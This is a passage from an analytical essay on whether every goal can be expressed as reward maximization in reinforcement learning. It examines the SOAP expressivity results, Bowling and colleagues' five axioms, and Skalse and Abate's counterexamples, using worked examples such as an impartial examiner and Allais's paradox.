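2. A reward function expresses that goal only if its start-state values separate the good policies from the bad ones.
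3. The reward may depend only on the current step, with the states as the environment defines them.
4. For some sets, no such reward function exists.
5. So some goals are not the maximization of reward.

Abel and colleagues prove the fourth line and present the first three as choices, which anyone claiming a refutation would have to defend. They list six assumptions, including deterministic policies, a fixed discount factor and Markov rewards, and call relaxing these a critical direction for future work. They describe their results as first steps toward understanding the hypothesis and do not claim to have refuted it.

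### Is a list of policies a goal?

Michael Bowling, John Martin, Abel and Dabney doubt that the result refutes the hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Alice's goal is a list of policies, Bob can achieve it by running one of them, which leaves him almost nothing to compute. Alice has a goal if she wants the water in a maze, but if she gives Bob the route, she has already solved the problem for him.

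This objection is valid for some SOAPs. When Alice accepts π21 and rejects π22 although Bob never reaches the second state, she distinguishes between two policies that always do the same thing. The objection also applies to most of the random sets in the experiments.

The objection does not apply to the either-or task, because Alice can state the task without listing policies. "Never take the same action twice in a row" could be a rule in a children's game, and π12 and π21 are the only deterministic policies that follow it. Alice can also state the task of circling a block in either direction without listing policies.

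Other goals concern what Bob would do in situations he may never meet. Suppose Bob screens one job applicant per run, from group A or group B with equal probability, and sets either a hard or an easy test. Alice doesn't mind which, as long as he would set the same test for both groups. Each run has only one applicant, so no single run shows whether he meets this standard. Impartiality is an ordinary thing to want from an examiner, but this SOAP has the same structure as the earlier one about the kitchen and the hall, so no reward function expresses it.

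The argument doesn't need every SOAP to be a goal. One inexpressible SOAP that somebody could sensibly want is enough, and there are several.

### Does reward have to capture the whole set?

A defender of the hypothesis can point out that Bob only needs to follow one acceptable policy. Alice can pick π12, reward its actions and get what she wanted. But no SOAP could be a counterexample under this standard, because reward can always make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate call the standard trivial for this reason.

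But the reward for π12 ranks π21 last, although Alice likes both equally. The reward describes a narrower goal than Alice's, and achieving that goal happens to satisfy hers. Similarly, a trip to Leeds would satisfy a traveller who wants to see Leeds or York, but it would be odd to describe the traveller's goal as seeing Leeds.

This defence also removes most of the hypothesis's content. If each deterministic policy Bob might follow has some reward that fits it, watching him follow one can't count against the claim that he maximizes reward. Sutton claimed that goals can be "well thought of" as reward maximization, which seems to require more than the existence of a fitting reward. The weaker standard may be enough for a designer who only needs a working robot.

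### Does the reward have to use the given states?

The weakest premise is the restriction on what the reward may depend on. Sutton's phrase, "received scalar signal", includes no such restriction. Alice can capture the either-or task by adding Bob's last action to the state and rewarding him for changing actions. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others that resolves the example by constructing extra state.

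Designers routinely add information about the past to the state. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so the result of a game depends on earlier positions as well as the current board. Winning at chess can still be expressed as maximizing reward, because a programmer can include in the state how many times each position has occurred.

Abel and colleagues restrict their analysis to Markov rewards because these are standard and easier to learn from, and because knowing their limits helps a designer see when to formulate a problem differently. These are good reasons to study Markov rewards, but a history-based reward is still a reward.

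So the either-or task refutes only a version of the hypothesis that Sutton didn't state. The impartial examiner is a harder case because, as with the kitchen and the hall, even a reward that depends on the full history can't express the task.

A defender of the hypothesis could let Alice read Bob's program and give him a reward of 1 if it sets both groups the same test. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by James MacGlashan and others that people also tend to give rewards that depend on the learner's whole policy, not just its current state. But if the reward can depend directly on the policy, then giving 1 to every policy on Alice's list can express any SOAP, and the hypothesis no longer excludes anything.

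### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues replace lists of policies with preferences over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a preference between lotteries over histories. The definition leaves out the environment, which only determines which histories Bob can produce. Alice prefers one policy to another if, at every history length beyond some point, she prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy produces.

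They then ask when a Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as Alice does. Their answer is that it can do so for every such comparison exactly when her preferences satisfy five axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility supplies the first four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, Alice prefers one or is indifferent between them. She always has a view.
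- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers it after someone replaces the same share of both with a third lottery C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ. The factor is between 0 and 1, and it may depend on the step but not on the histories.

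The last axiom refers to strength of preference, which sounds as if it presupposes numbers. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by using lotteries. Write t·A for the history A with the step t in front. The axiom requires Alice to be indifferent between these two:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

For γ = 0.9, the probabilities are 52.6% and 47.4%. For γ = 1, both are 50%, and the axiom means Alice doesn't care which of two equally likely histories gets delayed by a step.

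The first four axioms already give a version of the reward hypothesis. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, every history h has a utility u(h), and Alice prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Setting u to 0 for the empty history, she can reward each step by the change in utility it causes:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The rewards along a run then add up to the utility of the run. For the either-or task, u could be 0 as long as Bob has alternated and −1 once he has repeated an action, so he pays 1 at his first repetition and nothing afterwards. The trouble is that, for an arbitrary goal, computing this reward can take a complete memory of the run. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it makes utility follow the rule

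u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) depends only on the step itself.

Reward can express a SOAP such as {π11}, even though the SOAP appears to break completeness because Alice doesn't rank the bad policies. The reward function adds the missing comparisons. Whether reward can express a SOAP depends on whether Alice could fill in her missing preferences without violating an axiom.

### Are the axioms reasonable?

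Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether goals should have to satisfy all five axioms. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. Finding two outcomes incomparable is different from being indifferent between them. If Alice were indifferent between a just outcome and a happy one, a small improvement to either should make her prefer it, but if she found them incomparable, she might remain undecided. A reward function fixes how much happiness makes up for a given loss of justice, even if Alice has no view on that trade-off.

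They also mention Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox. In its usual form, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so this combination of choices violates independence.

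Bowling and colleagues answer evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing how people express a goal from how they behave while pursuing it. This is a reasonable answer when people blunder under pressure. It works less well when people have thought about Allais's choices and still stand by them, because the violation is then part of what they want.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If Alice prefers a fast delivery to a slow one and a slow one to a fire, she must accept some small enough risk of fire to get the faster delivery. Many people say they would accept no such risk, but most of them already accept a small risk of fire when they cook.

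### Which axiom does the either-or task violate?

Alice's preferences over the first two steps violate the fifth axiom, Temporal γ-indifference. If Bob begins with action 1, she prefers that he take action 2 next, but if he begins with action 2, she prefers action 1 next. The axiom allows a shared first step to weaken or remove her preference between two continuations, but not to reverse it, because γ can't be negative.

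Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their argument uses only the case where Bob begins with action 1. That case alone creates no contradiction, because Alice might prefer action 2 in the second state regardless of Bob's first action. The contradiction arises only if she also prefers action 1 there when Bob begins with action 2.

The task is compatible with the first four axioms, including independence, because a utility of 0 for alternating and −1 for repeating satisfies them all. Miura suggests, without proof, that SOAPs violate independence. This seems to contradict the result above, but the two accounts agree once it is clear what Alice is allowed to see.

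Suppose she looks in on Bob exactly once. At each step, if she hasn't looked yet, she looks with probability 10% and sees the current state and action. With γ = 0.9, her chance of seeing a given state-action pair is its entry in the visitation vector divided by 10. Under π12 she sees action 1 in the first state with probability 52.6% and action 2 in the second with probability 47.4%. Each policy is thus a lottery over state-action pairs. If her preferences over such lotteries satisfy the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each pair a utility. That utility is a Markov reward, and a policy's expected utility is a tenth of its start-state value.

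Alice prefers π12 to π11 and π21 to π22. Applying independence twice gives

½π12 + ½π21 is better than ½π11 + ½π21, which is better than ½π11 + ½π22,

where ½π12 + ½π21 means that Bob tosses a coin once and then follows one of the two policies forever. But from a single look, the first mixture and the last are the same lottery. Either one shows her each action in the first state with probability 26.3% and each action in the second with probability 23.7%. She would have to prefer a lottery to itself.

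Miura's suggestion therefore needs the assumption that two mixtures of policies are equally good if they have the same expected discounted visits. Alice has no reason to accept this if she can watch whole runs, because Bob always alternates after one result of the coin toss and never does after the other. So for the either-or task, we should give up the idea that single moments contain everything she cares about, and we can keep independence.

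Watching whole runs doesn't help with the impartial examiner. A coin toss between "hard for everyone" and "easy for everyone" gives each combination of group and test a probability of 1/4, and so does a coin toss between the two discriminating policies. Both coin tosses produce the same distribution of complete histories, so preferring both impartial policies to both discriminating ones violates independence as Bowling and colleagues define it. Alice might even accept the second coin toss, despite rejecting each of its policies individually, because it gives both groups the same odds of a hard test.

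Miura's thresholds have the same effect, since a coin toss between π11 and π22 meets them although neither policy does on its own. Under independence, a lottery between two options is never better than both. Bowling and colleagues remark that the extra expressive power of Miura's rewards requires giving up at least one axiom.

| Task | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|
| Accept π21 but not π22, when Bob never reaches the second state | The assumption that policies with the same histories are equally good |
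| Either-or task | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Same test for both groups | Independence |
| A minimum for each of several expected totals | Independence |
| Absolute priority of one total over another | Continuity |

### The case that the hypothesis is false

Skalse and Abate took the opposing position in their 2022 paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They argued that multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks are natural to describe, and proved that no scalar Markov reward function expresses them. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they cover the same three classes but claim only to clarify what standard reward functions can express. This more modest claim is easier to defend, because some of the classes pose a bigger problem for the hypothesis than others.

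Risk aversion poses the least difficulty for the reward hypothesis. The designer who prefers a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing might value each run at the square root of its total, which makes the certain 5 worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. This is ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies the first four axioms. She can set the reward at each step to the increase in the square root of the run's total so far. The agent then maximizes the expected sum of a scalar signal, as Sutton's wording requires, although the signal depends on the total the agent has already accumulated.

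Skalse and Abate themselves prove that modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the start, have a suitable Markov reward in each environment taken separately. Modal tasks therefore refute the hypothesis only if one reward function has to work in every environment. They also fall outside Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, because they can depend on more than the history. A robot that walks into a cellar may have the same history whether or not the door has locked behind it, but Alice objects only if it has locked.

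The multi-objective tasks are harder to reconcile with the reward hypothesis. Suppose action 1 gives a meal to one patient and action 2 gives it to another, and Alice ranks policies by the smaller of the two patients' expected totals. Feeding only the first patient or only the second scores 0, while tossing a coin at the start to decide whom to feed scores 5. Any scalar reward that depends only on the run, however much memory it uses, gives the coin toss the average of the other two policies' values, so it can't rank the toss above both.

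Skalse and Abate compare their theorem on such rules with one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Under his conditions, if individuals and the group all maximize expected utility, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A defender of the reward hypothesis can side with Harsanyi and say that Alice should add up the meals, which means treating her goal as mistaken. Or the defender can say that Alice values each patient having had a chance, and that the history should record how Bob chose. This keeps the hypothesis by adding to the description of what happened, but a defender who can add to it without limit ends up in the same position as the one who reads Bob's program.

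Bowling and colleagues present the axioms as the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, and decline to call it true or false. Skalse and Abate object that the axioms are hard to use in practice. A designer who wants a taxi to balance safety, punctuality and energy use would have to check her preferences over every lottery of journeys. Using Skalse and Abate's theorem, she could instead check whether she is willing to trade the three at fixed rates, which is simpler.

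### Reward as form, preference as meaning

Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's form (reward) from its meaning (a preference over policies). This changes the question, because getting from rewards to a preference requires further rules. One rule combines rewards over time and across chance events, usually into an expected discounted sum, and another turns the resulting values into a preference. Under other rules, the same rewards can produce a different preference. For example, using the absolute value of the expected total made the either-or task expressible.

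On this reading, an inexpressible SOAP is a task that one kind of reward cannot express. That doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a richer kind of reward might express it. This resolves part of the dispute, because "are all goals reward maximization?" becomes a family of questions, each about a particular kind of reward, a rule for adding it up, and a class of preferences. The theorem about SOAPs answers one of these questions and Bowling and colleagues' theorem answers another, so the two no longer appear to conflict.

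The reading also separates what a goal means from how useful its form is. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The goals are nearly the same, but the second is easier to plan from because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. A designer may likewise choose Markov reward because it is easy to plan with, and accept that some goals must be expressed in another language.

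Abel and Ho's account depends on the claim that goals mean preferences, which is close to the first premise of the argument against the hypothesis. They speculate that any account of goals related to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Two years earlier, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan had called preferences "just another language for characterizing goals". If that is right, a SOAP that no reward expresses is a statement in one language that cannot be translated into another, and it remains open which language, if either, describes the goal correctly.

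Using policies as the meaning of a goal has a further problem. In a maze with the water in the left corner, "reach the water" and "reach the left corner" pick out the same policies, so on this account they mean the same thing. But the two goals require different policies if someone moves the water, and Abel and Ho themselves treat the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge as a mark of having one. To keep the goals distinct, the preference would have to cover either policies in every environment Bob might face or, as Bowling and colleagues propose, histories. With histories, though, the impartial examiner again has no consistent preference that satisfies independence.
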